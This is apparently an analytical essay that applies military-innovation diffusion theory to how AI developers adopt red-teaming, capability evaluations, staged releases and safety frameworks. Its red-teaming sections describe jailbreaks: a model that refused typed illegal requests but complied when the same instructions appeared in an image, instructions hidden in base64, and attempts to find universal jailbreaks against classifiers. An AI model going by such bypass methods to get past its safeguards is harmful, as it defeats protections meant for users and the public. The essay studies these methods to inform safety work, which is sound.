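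Horowitz explains the difference by who could learn from whom. In direct diffusion, members of one group meet or train with members of another and pass on what they know. In indirect diffusion, a group reads or hears about what another has done and imitates it. He thinks religious networks made direct contact easier. Nearly all the religious groups in his data were Islamic, and he cautions that he cannot test whether other religious networks would have worked the same way.

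Contact matters in this theory because adopters need some tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working with those who have it. In the mid-1990s, Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members. Its leaders still sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite clear theological disagreements, according to the official American inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Horowitz concludes that wanting an innovation and being able to pay for it may not be enough to adopt it.

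Horowitz's statistics give this some support. Groups with a strong link to Al Qaeda had about six and a half times the odds of adopting, with other factors held constant. He also mapped the groups' contacts and found that almost every adopter had a direct or indirect link to an earlier adopter. The map is weaker evidence because it shows only adopters. It would mean much less if most groups that never adopted had such links too.

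A group may also decide to adopt first and then look for teachers, in which case the link is a result of the decision. Horowitz replies that if groups look for help, there must be something they can't easily learn alone. This is a good argument that tacit knowledge exists, but it doesn't show that a group with no interest in an innovation will adopt it after meeting someone who knows how.

The Provisional IRA, which never adopted suicide bombing, shows how hard it is to tell inability from unwillingness. Horowitz points to the group's age, its army-like structure and its standards for a successful operation, which included the safety of its members. He treats these standards as a sign of a narrow critical task, but they could just as well reflect a preference for keeping its members alive. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca argue instead that the IRA depended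 on local supporters whom civilian deaths would have driven away. Horowitz answers that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka depended on local people to about the same degree and adopted suicide bombing anyway. That is a fair objection to their theory as a general rule, but they may still be right about the IRA.

### The dispute with Gilli and Gilli

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, concluded that suicide bombing does not support adoption-capacity theory once the problems in the research design are fixed. They argued that groups adopt suicide bombing because of tactical incentives, since a group that faces a militarily superior state has more reason to look for unusual methods.

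Horowitz replied in January 2015 on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars. He described them as arguing that the strategic environment explains adoption better than organizational factors do. Gilli and Gilli (2015) then answered him point by point in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

Gilli and Gilli first object that Horowitz should not have used an organization's age as his measure. Horowitz borrowed the idea of "disruptive" innovation from Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied why successful companies miss important new technologies. Christensen wrote about large companies, and gave examples of young ones that failed to adapt and old ones that succeeded. Gilli and Gilli therefore used size, sorting groups into four bands from under 100 members to over 10,000. If big organizations are rigid, the bigger groups should have adopted less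 often. Instead, size either made no significant difference or was associated with more adoption.

Horowitz called this a misunderstanding. He wrote that his theory draws on a wide range of management research, especially Rebecca Henderson's study of companies that made equipment for printing computer chips. He also thought the size bands were too coarse, since they would put a group of 100 with a group of nearly 1,000. In his view, the important question is whether a group is large enough to adopt and still small enough to innovate.

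Gilli and Gilli make the stronger case in this exchange. They point out that Henderson wrote about *large* established firms, and that Horowitz suggested in a 2010 footnote that size might reduce adoption but lacked the data to test it, data that they then found. When Horowitz reran the analysis with other cutoffs, the results were similar to theirs. This removes a second measure that could have supported the claim that age matters, though it doesn't prove that age is irrelevant.

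The way Horowitz calculated age is a more serious problem. He counted from each group's founding to 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group active only in 1983 gets an age of 23, and a group active only in 2005 gets an age of 1, though both lasted a year and neither had time to become bureaucratic. Because his measure depends only on the founding date, he found that groups founded later adopted more often, and they might have done so for reasons other than being less bureaucratic.

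The most obvious is the September 11 attacks of 2001, since 18 of the 41 adopters began after them. Some of these groups may have formed with suicide bombing already in mind, in which case their adoption would not show that youth made them flexible. A group that began in 1987 had also seen more examples of suicide bombing in its first ten years than a group that began in 1977. Exposure and imitation could produce the same pattern without any difference in organizational capital.

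Horowitz had expected part of this objection. His 2010 article lists how old each group was when it adopted, and most were young even in the 1980s and 1990s. In his reply, he tried a new measure of age, accounted for when groups stopped operating, and dropped those that had disappeared before 1987. He also restated his main prediction that groups that began before 1981, the last year before the tactic first appeared, should adopt less often than groups that began afterward.

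That prediction is reasonable, but it changes the theory. A group that starts after an innovation appears doesn't need to be flexible, because it has no old routine to give up and can build in the new one from the beginning, as Germany could build dreadnoughts without a large old fleet to replace. This would explain why newcomers often adopt first. It does little to predict which older organizations will manage to change, which is harder and more useful to know.

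The deepest disagreement is over how much the groups wanted to use the tactic. Horowitz assumed that every group had an interest in considering it because all of them faced a constant threat of extinction. Gilli and Gilli see no reason to think all 233 groups wanted it equally. If they didn't, some of the 192 non-adopters could have adopted it but chose not to, and Horowitz's analysis wrongly treats them as incapable.

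In 2010, Horowitz considered whether older groups with political wings might hold back from suicide bombing to protect their political prospects. He answered that Hezbollah and Hamas had political wings and adopted it anyway. His answer doesn't address other reasons a group might not want to adopt an innovation.

Gilli and Gilli measured incentives by the number of tanks and other armored vehicles the enemy state had per 100 soldiers. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt. With this factor included, Horowitz's key variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. This means his original finding is fragile, but it doesn't prove that organizational capital had no effect, since the data may be too thin to show one.

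Their measure has problems too. Horowitz pointed out that the attacks are mostly against fixed targets, such as bases and police stations, and that Gilli and Gilli had not shown that countries with more tanks protect their buildings better. The data also stop in 2001, just before the decade in which the tactic was most common. Horowitz also thought that, because terrorism is a weapon of the weak, any link to strong armies might only reflect where terrorist campaigns happen.

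Gilli and Gilli replied that about 77% of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which are usually well guarded. Their result held up when they used figures from 1981 to rule out that the attacks had caused the military buildup, and when they controlled for national wealth and type of government. They added that a crude measure normally makes a correlation look weaker than it is. That is true when the errors are random, which nobody has shown here. Still, a country that armors its patrols probably also guards its police stations.

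On balance, the data on 233 groups are too weak to support Horowitz's conclusion. A group's founding date is a proxy for too many things, and the analysis has no direct measure of what each group wanted. But this is a problem with only one test. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that organizational factors matter for military innovation in general, and in separate work they found that organizational challenges have limited the spread of drone warfare. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the Soviet carrier program, because the Soviet Union clearly tried to adopt carriers. Horowitz mentions one armed group, the FARC in Colombia, that reportedly attempted suicide bombing and failed. A few more known attempts like this would be better evidence about capacity than a long list of groups that never adopted the tactic, and the same is true for AI developers.

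### Threats, promotions and culture

If the will to adopt matters as much as Gilli and Gilli think, a theory of adoption has to explain where it comes from. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed forces left to themselves rarely change much, because change threatens their routines and their independence. In his account, civilian leaders become alarmed and step in when the danger from abroad grows, often with help from a dissenting officer who knows the details they don't.

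His best-known example is British air defense before the Second World War. The air force's leaders preferred bombers. In 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defense, pushed for more fighters, and Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, built the system of radar stations and control rooms that would direct them. On this account, organizations are most likely to adopt when they face a serious threat and someone above them can overrule them. Their age and research budget matter less.

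In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that dissenters usually lack influence and that civilians seldom know enough to redesign a military. He thought peacetime innovation comes from respected senior officers who create a new career path, so that young officers who specialize in the new method can rise to the top. This process is slow because those young officers need years to reach senior rank.

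Rosen's theory can explain a difference between British and American carrier aviation that Horowitz's measure of age cannot. Neither country had recently lost a major war or changed its regime when the carrier appeared, so by that measure both navies were old. But in 1921 the U.S. Navy put aviation under William Moffett, a rear admiral who had commanded a battleship and whom other admirals took seriously. A 1926 law then allowed only aviators to command carriers, so an ambitious pilot could hope to become an admiral without giving up aviation. In Britain, the new Royal Air Force had taken over the navy's aircraft in 1918, which left the navy with few senior officers who had made their careers in flying.

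Career paths also help explain why contact with experts sometimes achieves very little. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana, 2019) compares Japan between 1868 and 1912 with Indonesia during the Cold War. Both sought foreign military knowledge, and Indonesia had thousands of American-trained officers. Yet Indonesia's army changed only slightly, while Japan's armed forces had thoroughly westernized by the mid-1890s.

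Laksmana compared who got promoted in Japan's military and Indonesia's army. About half of Japan's 684 generals and admirals had some background in Western studies, and this background significantly predicted retiring at one of the highest ranks. In Indonesia, only about 16% of 677 army generals had any American education or training, and it was not significantly related to how successfully they ended their careers. Indonesia had plenty of direct diffusion, but the people who brought the knowledge home had little chance to use it.

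The comparison is imperfect because Japan hired foreign trainers on commercial contracts and so controlled what its officers learned, while the United States treated training in Indonesia mainly as a tool against communism. Japan may also have promoted officers with Western learning because its leaders had already decided to westernize. The promotions would then be part of how adoption happened rather than its original cause. Even so, outsiders can observe a change in who gets promoted, and it is better evidence of intent than a policy statement.

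All these theories assume that organizations adopt a practice mainly because it works, and cultural accounts question this. *The Sources of Military Change* (2002), edited by Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, treats culture as a cause alongside politics and technology. Farrell's research on Ireland describes how the Irish won independence from Britain in a guerrilla war, then built a small conventional army on the British model, though it could never have won a conventional war against Britain. They copied what a proper army was supposed to look like. Waltz also expected states to imitate each other, but to copy methods that would help them survive.

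In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky found that culture can also affect which part of an innovation arrives first. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Soviet theorists worked out how precision weapons and new sensors would transform war, though Soviet industry struggled to produce them. The Americans were building those weapons but took about another decade to develop a comparable theory. Israel used such weapons successfully in battle before it had much of a theory. It would therefore be hard to say which of the three adopted first. Adamsky traces these differences to national habits of thought, with the Soviets starting from theory, the Americans from engineering and the Israelis from immediate problems.

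Horowitz regards arguments about culture as broadly compatible with his own, since both imply that an innovation is hard to adopt if it disrupts an organization's identity. He also warns that cultural arguments can become circular. An "open" culture can't explain why a military adopted something new if the adoption is the only evidence of that culture. His own theory runs the same risk with organizational capital. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the cause separately from the outcome, and he commends Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire for showing the value of doing so for culture. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, used survey data, experiments and case studies to examine whether collectivism, a cultural emphasis on the group over the individual, makes adoption more likely. They argue that collectivism makes adoption easier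 by making recruitment easier, so culture may affect what a group is able to do as well as what it wants to do.

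## What does each practice demand of a developer?

Applying Horowitz's theory to AI safety requires knowing how much money each practice takes and how much it forces a developer to change. Inferring this from which developers have adopted which practices would be circular, so the evidence has to come from the practices themselves. Developers rarely publish what their safety work costs, but they do report how many experts they hired, how long tests ran and who made the final decision, which is enough to rank the practices roughly.

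### Red-teaming

A developer can start red-teaming with few resources. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team and conclude that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on a picture. Developers of weaker models may also have less to test, because a model that can't read an encoding such as base64 can't follow instructions hidden in it.

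Costs grow with the amount of testing. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024. It could no longer do everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a program that generates attacks and scores the responses, and released it for anyone to use. Other developers can therefore avoid some of the costs Microsoft had to pay. They would still need specialists to judge responses about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team found automated scoring unreliable.

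OpenAI's campaigns with outside testers cost more. Ahmad and colleagues give no dollar figures, but they say the work takes a lot of time and money and warn that organizations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. Staff have to write instructions, provide a suitable interface and sometimes prepare a version of the model without safeguards, which can take separate engineering work. Afterward they go through the testers' examples, decide which ones break an existing policy, and write a new policy if none applies. Automated tests based on the findings make later rounds cheaper. But as models improve, testers need more expertise to judge the answers and more effort to break the safeguards.

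The demands of red teaming on an organization depend on what happens to the findings. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. Such a team achieves little unless the product teams, which have their own deadlines, act on what it finds.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Testing often started only after engineers had built the product (11 interviewees) and sometimes just before its release (4). By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a late launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.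 The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

Red-teamers often had too little standing to resist such pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues compare red-teaming to the disruptive innovations that Christensen studied, because it challenges decisions that powerful people have already made and brings in no direct profit. Horowitz's theory also predicts that organizations will resist such a practice.

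The study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers found their interviewees through social networks and referrals, and five of the 17 were university researchers. Several others tested narrow products, such as an app for trying on makeup, rather than general-purpose models. Still, the interviews suggest that red-teaming takes little organizational change when the findings lead to small repairs, such as a better filter, but a great deal when they could stop a launch.

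### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The cheapest evaluations are automated question sets, which mostly take computing time once someone has written them. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its Mythos system, are an example of the more expensive kind.

More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, tested how much Mythos could help with biological weapons, and two specialists did the same for chemical weapons. Anthropic also ran two human uplift trials. In one, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Twelve used Mythos, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 errors, each enough to make the procedure fail. The Mythos group made an average of 4.3 of these errors, and the Opus group made 6.6.

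In the other trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. Outside graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to work.

The 22 people who used Mythos in these trials worked for at most 352 hours in total. At an assumed $150 an hour, their time would cost about $53,000. Recruiting, grading and Anthropic's own staff would raise the total, perhaps to several times that amount, but any company that can pay to train a leading model could afford it.

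Time and expertise are harder to supply. The trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and used automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the final one. A developer that wants such results before launch has to plan the trials while the model is still in training, or delay the launch until they are finished.

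Better models are also harder to evaluate. Mythos scored so high on many of the automated tests that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied more on expert opinion, past trends and reports from its own staff. It also admitted finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. Anthropic has run such evaluations for years, and a newcomer would probably make more of these mistakes, which suggests that evaluation takes a good deal of tacit knowledge as well as money.

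Testing also competes with training for computer chips. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that leading companies such as Microsoft are in a position to emphasize security, while companies trying to catch up think mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. This is one person's impression of the industry, but it is plausible, because a developer that is short of chips has to give up more training for every hour it spends on tests.

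### Staged deployment

Anthropic released Mythos in stages over several months of 2026, and the order of events shows how much a demanding staged release involves.

| Date | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's own staff, after a 24-hour safety review |
| Early April | About 50 selected organizations |
| Early June | About 150 more organizations, by invitation |
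| June 9 | The public (Fable 5, with safeguards) and selected partners (Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards) |
| Mid-June | Access suspended worldwide after a U.S. government order |
| June 26 | Some "trusted partners" allowed to use Mythos 5 again |
| Later | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both available again |

The February review was the first time Anthropic had held a model back from wide use by its own staff to check its behavior. In April, the company gave a preview to organizations that build or protect important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their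 stated value, and some of the partners may have become paying customers. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company later invited about 150 more organizations.

Before giving the public access to these models, Anthropic built new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack these safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to help it detect attacks.

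The safeguards also made the product less useful for some customers. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but they sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. An Anthropic manager told the news site Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to a wider group of vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between the restricted preview and the public version. How much revenue Anthropic lost in that time isn't public.

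Most staged releases need much less than this. A developer can let a few trusted customers use a model for two weeks, collect their complaints and then open it to everyone. Mythos needed more because Anthropic had already found that the model could break into widely used software. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which was a general precaution against dangers that nobody had identified. A specific danger probably makes it easier for managers to accept a delay.

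A staged release is not always evidence that a developer has adopted staging as a practice of its own. Anthropic chose the April restriction itself, although its safety framework did not require it. The U.S. Commerce Department imposed the June suspension within days of the public release, citing national security, and Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). Two weeks later, the department allowed some partners to regain access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, similar government restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

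### Why open weights rule out most staging

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept working.

The other parts of the release also depended on that control. A person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers, and nothing reroutes dangerous questions to a weaker model. The developer can't log the traffic or give vetted researchers a less restricted version than everyone else. If outsiders discover a new attack after release, the developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it.

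Developers of open-weight models can still do some staging before they publish the weights. They can give outside testers private access, release smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or run the model as a hosted service for a few months. Any of these steps can reveal reasons not to publish. But hosted use shows little about what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so these developers need better evaluations before release than developers of hosted models do.

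A developer that has built its business or reputation on open-weight models would have to give up its usual way of releasing them to adopt full staging. In Horowitz's terms, this would disrupt the organization's critical task. A practice that requires only a modest change at one developer can therefore require a fundamental one at another.

### Safety frameworks

Writing a safety framework takes very little work or money because examples are already available. Following it takes as much of both as the evaluations and safeguards it calls for. Anthropic's framework, for example, requires regular reports on the risks from all its models, plus a new published analysis whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Staff have to keep writing these documents as long as the company releases better models.

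The biggest organizational change is in who may stop a release. At Anthropic, specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about what the results mean for the company's risk assessment. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without top executives' agreement.

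A chief executive has to answer for the whole company, which is a reason to give them the final say over the framework. But then the framework restrains the company only as long as the chief executive wants it to. A framework that binds its developer takes power from the people who would have to approve it, so it should be the hardest of the four practices to adopt in full. Most red-teaming results, by contrast, only create work for the engineers who have to fix the flaws.

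### Which practices should spread first?

The table ranks the four practices from 1 (least demanding) to 4 (most demanding). It assumes that developers actually follow the practices they adopt. The ranks are inferences from the cases above, since nobody has measured these demands across developers.

| Practice | Money | Organizational change | Expected order of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 | 1 | First |
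| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3 | 2 | Second |
| Staged deployment of a hosted model | 4 | 3 | Third |
| Binding safety framework | 1 | 4 | Last |

The framework's low rank for money covers only writing and administering it, because the evaluations and staged releases it requires have their own rows. Staged deployment ranks highest because of releases like Mythos, although a short preview for a few customers would cost less than an uplift trial.

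The expected order of adoption depends more on how much each practice changes the organization than on how much it costs. The documented costs are modest for a company that can pay to train a leading model, and a company cannot make its chief executive share power by spending more. The order could be different for a small developer. If its founders already agree that safety staff may stop a release, it could adopt a binding framework with a few simple tests long before it could afford uplift trials.

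The easy parts of each practice are likely to spread before the difficult ones. More developers will probably run automated question sets than uplift trials, and more will probably use red-teaming to improve filters than to reconsider a launch. Frameworks that developers only publish are likely to spread faster than binding ones.

An early survey gives the ranking some support. In spring 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits about 50 possible practices. 98% agreed that leading developers should do red-teaming, and the same share agreed that they should evaluate dangerous capabilities. More experts objected to practices that limit what a developer may build or release. For example, 16.2% disagreed with avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and 13.7% disagreed with a rule against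 unsafe open-source releases. These are still small minorities (13.7% of 51 people is seven), and the survey measured approval of the practices, which is easier than carrying them out.

OpenAI's history doesn't fit the order well, because it released GPT-2 in stages three years before it began using outside red-teamers for its major releases. This shows that a developer with a strong enough reason can start with one of the more demanding steps, although a single staged release isn't a regular practice.

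### Benefits for others and help for rivals

The most important difference between military innovations and AI safety practices is who benefits from them. A developer that masters dangerous-capability evaluations mainly makes other people safer, whereas a navy itself becomes stronger when it masters carrier warfare. If the developer's tests prevent a model from helping someone to build a biological weapon, the people who would have died benefit most, and few of them are likely to be the developer's customers. This difference limits how far Horowitz's theory can explain who adopts AI safety practices.

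The benefit of a safety practice is also hard to see. Every government saw at Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, but competitors have little reason to be impressed by an attack that a safety practice prevented. They are more likely to learn from a disaster at a developer that skipped the practice.

Delay makes the difference larger. A navy may be weaker for a few years while it retrains its pilots, but it expects to gain an advantage over its rivals eventually. A developer that postpones a release gives its rivals time to win customers or catch up, and the delay may not make its model any more attractive to buyers. Waltz's theory holds that competition pushes states to copy whatever works, but competition can push AI developers to drop a safety practice even if it works.

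Developers seem to worry about their rivals. The Future of Life Institute found that when the four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause, some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. They may sincerely fear their rivals, or they may be using them as an excuse for a change they wanted anyway.

Safety practices do bring the developer some benefits. Red-teamers discovered that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. This could help a fraudster, but it was also a defect that customers would have disliked. Microsoft's red team found an outdated component in a video-processing service that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, and the service's engineers replaced it. Early access to Mythos helped Anthropic's partners protect their software, and probably improved Anthropic's relations with some of the world's largest technology companies.

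Developers will therefore probably adopt practices that protect their own products sooner than practices that prevent rare disasters elsewhere. xAI's bug bounty, for example, covers only ordinary security flaws.

Delay also hurts some developers more than others. A developer whose model is clearly ahead may lose few customers by waiting two months, because those customers can't get anything as good elsewhere, but the same wait may make a model that is slightly behind obsolete. In Horowitz's theory, an innovation that is inexpensive and easy to adopt should spread fast, but a practice with both qualities may not if developers gain little from it and lose a lot by waiting.

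### A simple condition for adoption

The considerations above can be put into a rule. A developer adopts a practice if

B + P ≥ F + O/K + D

B is the benefit to the developer itself, and P is the penalties it avoids by adopting the practice, such as fines or lost customers. F is the practice's financial cost, O is the organizational change it requires, and K is the developer's organizational capital. D is what the developer loses through delay, including any advantage that rivals gain. O is divided by K because a flexible organization can make the same change more easily. The rule leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so a practice that would save thousands of lives can still fail it.

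This rule is an illustration with arbitrary units, and it doesn't come from Horowitz or any study of AI developers. Suppose B is 6, P is 0, F is 2, O is 6 and D is 3, and two developers differ only in their organizational capital.

| Developer | B + P | F + O/K + D | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible (K = 6) | 6 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | Yes |
| Rigid (K = 2) | 6 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | No |
| Rigid, after K rises to 6 | 6 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | Yes |
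| Rigid, after P rises to 2 | 8 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | Yes |
| Flexible, after D rises to 6 | 6 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | No |

The rigid developer will adopt the practice if it learns to change more easily, or if a regulator or customer puts enough pressure on it. The flexible developer drops the practice when delays start to hurt it more, even though it is still as capable of following the practice as before.

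Extra organizational capital helps most when a developer has little of it. Raising K from 2 to 3 lowers the total cost by 1, while raising it from 6 to 7 lowers it by only about 0.14. When D is 6, no amount of organizational capital makes the practice worthwhile, because money and delay alone add 8 to the total cost and the benefit is only 6. The flexible developer would then need a penalty of at least 3 to resume the practice.

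P can also depend on what other companies do. An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that regulators were unlikely to single out their company, so "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. If regulators punish only the least compliant company, the others face no penalty.

The rule leaves out a lot. It treats money as just another cost, but a developer that can't raise the money can't adopt the practice, however much it would gain. Flexible developers may also lose less time because they can run tests alongside other work, in which case K would lower D as well. And nobody knows the true value of B, so two leaders with the same budget and staff can reach different decisions because they disagree about how dangerous their models are.

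Even so, the example shows why a missing practice is hard to interpret. The rigid developer and the flexible one that would lose a lot by delaying look the same from outside, since neither has the practice. Training and advice could change the rigid developer's decision but not the flexible one's.

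## Which characteristics of developers go with adoption?

Comparing developers that have adopted safety practices with those that haven't can show what the adopters have in common, but not why a practice is missing. The most detailed comparison covers 16 companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The high scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, not the richest or youngest companies. The Forum is an industry association of large AI developers that began in July 2023 and shares safety methods.

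### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including promises to red-team their models, protect the weights from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

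*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. A company got a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The study counted evidence up to December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, whereas two people guessing at random would agree on about half. The team settled the rest by discussion.

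The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple came last with four.

| Company | Score | Signed | In the Forum by end of 2024 | Showed internal red-teaming | Reported tests for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
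| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Sept. 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Palantir | 47% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Cohere | 43% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Scale AI | 40% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Adobe | 37% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
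| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No | No | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | Sept. 2023 | No | No | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No | No | No |

A "no" in the last two columns means that the company's documents didn't meet the standard, which is strict. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it didn't show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

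Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the October 2025 conference version by Wang and colleagues still prints both. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks on this commitment by default because the researchers decided it doesn't develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% with those marks and 16.7% without them, and protecting weights is the weakest area either way. The text also lists Palantir at 36.7% overall, but its indicator scores add up to 46.7%, a difference of three indicators. The table above uses the indicator scores because they reproduce the published averages.

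These results describe 2024 and cover only four of the nine developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index, because xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese developers never signed. The sample therefore includes only companies that were willing to make a public promise. Many of the 30 indicators also have little to do with the practices discussed here. For example, companies could earn points for training workers to use AI or for supporting research on climate change.

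The indicators that do relate to those practices separate Forum members from the other companies more sharply than the total scores do. All six members showed that they did internal red-teaming, compared with one of the ten other companies. Five of the six members had reported tests for severe risks, and none of the other ten had. The gap is much smaller for outside red-teaming (four of six against four of ten), but the standard for it was lower. Cohere and Nvidia each got the point for taking part in the same public red-teaming event.

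### Signing early and joining the Forum

Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Two of the 30 points were for sharing information with competitors, and Wang and colleagues gave both to every Forum member because of its membership. The scoring also narrows the gap, because companies whose main models don't produce sound or images automatically got all four points for watermarking, and most of those companies are outside the Forum. Without the six indicators for information sharing and watermarking, members average 68% and the others 35%, so the gap is almost the same.

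Companies that signed early also scored higher on average, but early signing overlaps almost entirely with Forum membership. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Six of the July signatories are the Forum's six members, and they average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, below the September average.

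Inflection is only one case, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff for evidence. After that, Inflection might well have neglected its safety documents whatever association it belonged to. Still, its case shows that a company could sign in the first round and then do little that outsiders could see. No Forum member signed late, so the data can't show whether joining the Forum would have been enough without the early promise.

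### Money

Apple and Nvidia, which were among the most valuable companies in the world in 2024, scored 13% and 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and came first and second. Stability AI was short of cash that year and Adobe was not, but they got the same score, at the bottom of the table.

Apple is the weaker of the two counterexamples. It had signed only five months before the cutoff, and its models were small and built mainly for its own devices. Nvidia had been a signatory for 15 months. It mostly sells chips, but it also trains and releases language models, and it could easily have paid for any test that Anthropic ran. Similarly, in the 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, has practically the same overall score as the much smaller Z.ai.

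A lack of money may still limit what smaller developers can do, but it can't explain why Nvidia did less than Anthropic.

### Age

Horowitz expects young organizations to adopt more readily than old ones, and the nine developers in the 2026 index allow a rough test. The table ranks them by age, oldest first, and by score, highest first.

| Developer | Founded | Age rank | Score rank | Difference | Difference squared |
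|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2004 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| xAI | 2023 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

(The last three share ranks 7, 8 and 9, so each gets 8.)

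A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n companies and squared differences that add up to S, the usual formula is

1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 56) / (9 × 80) = 0.53

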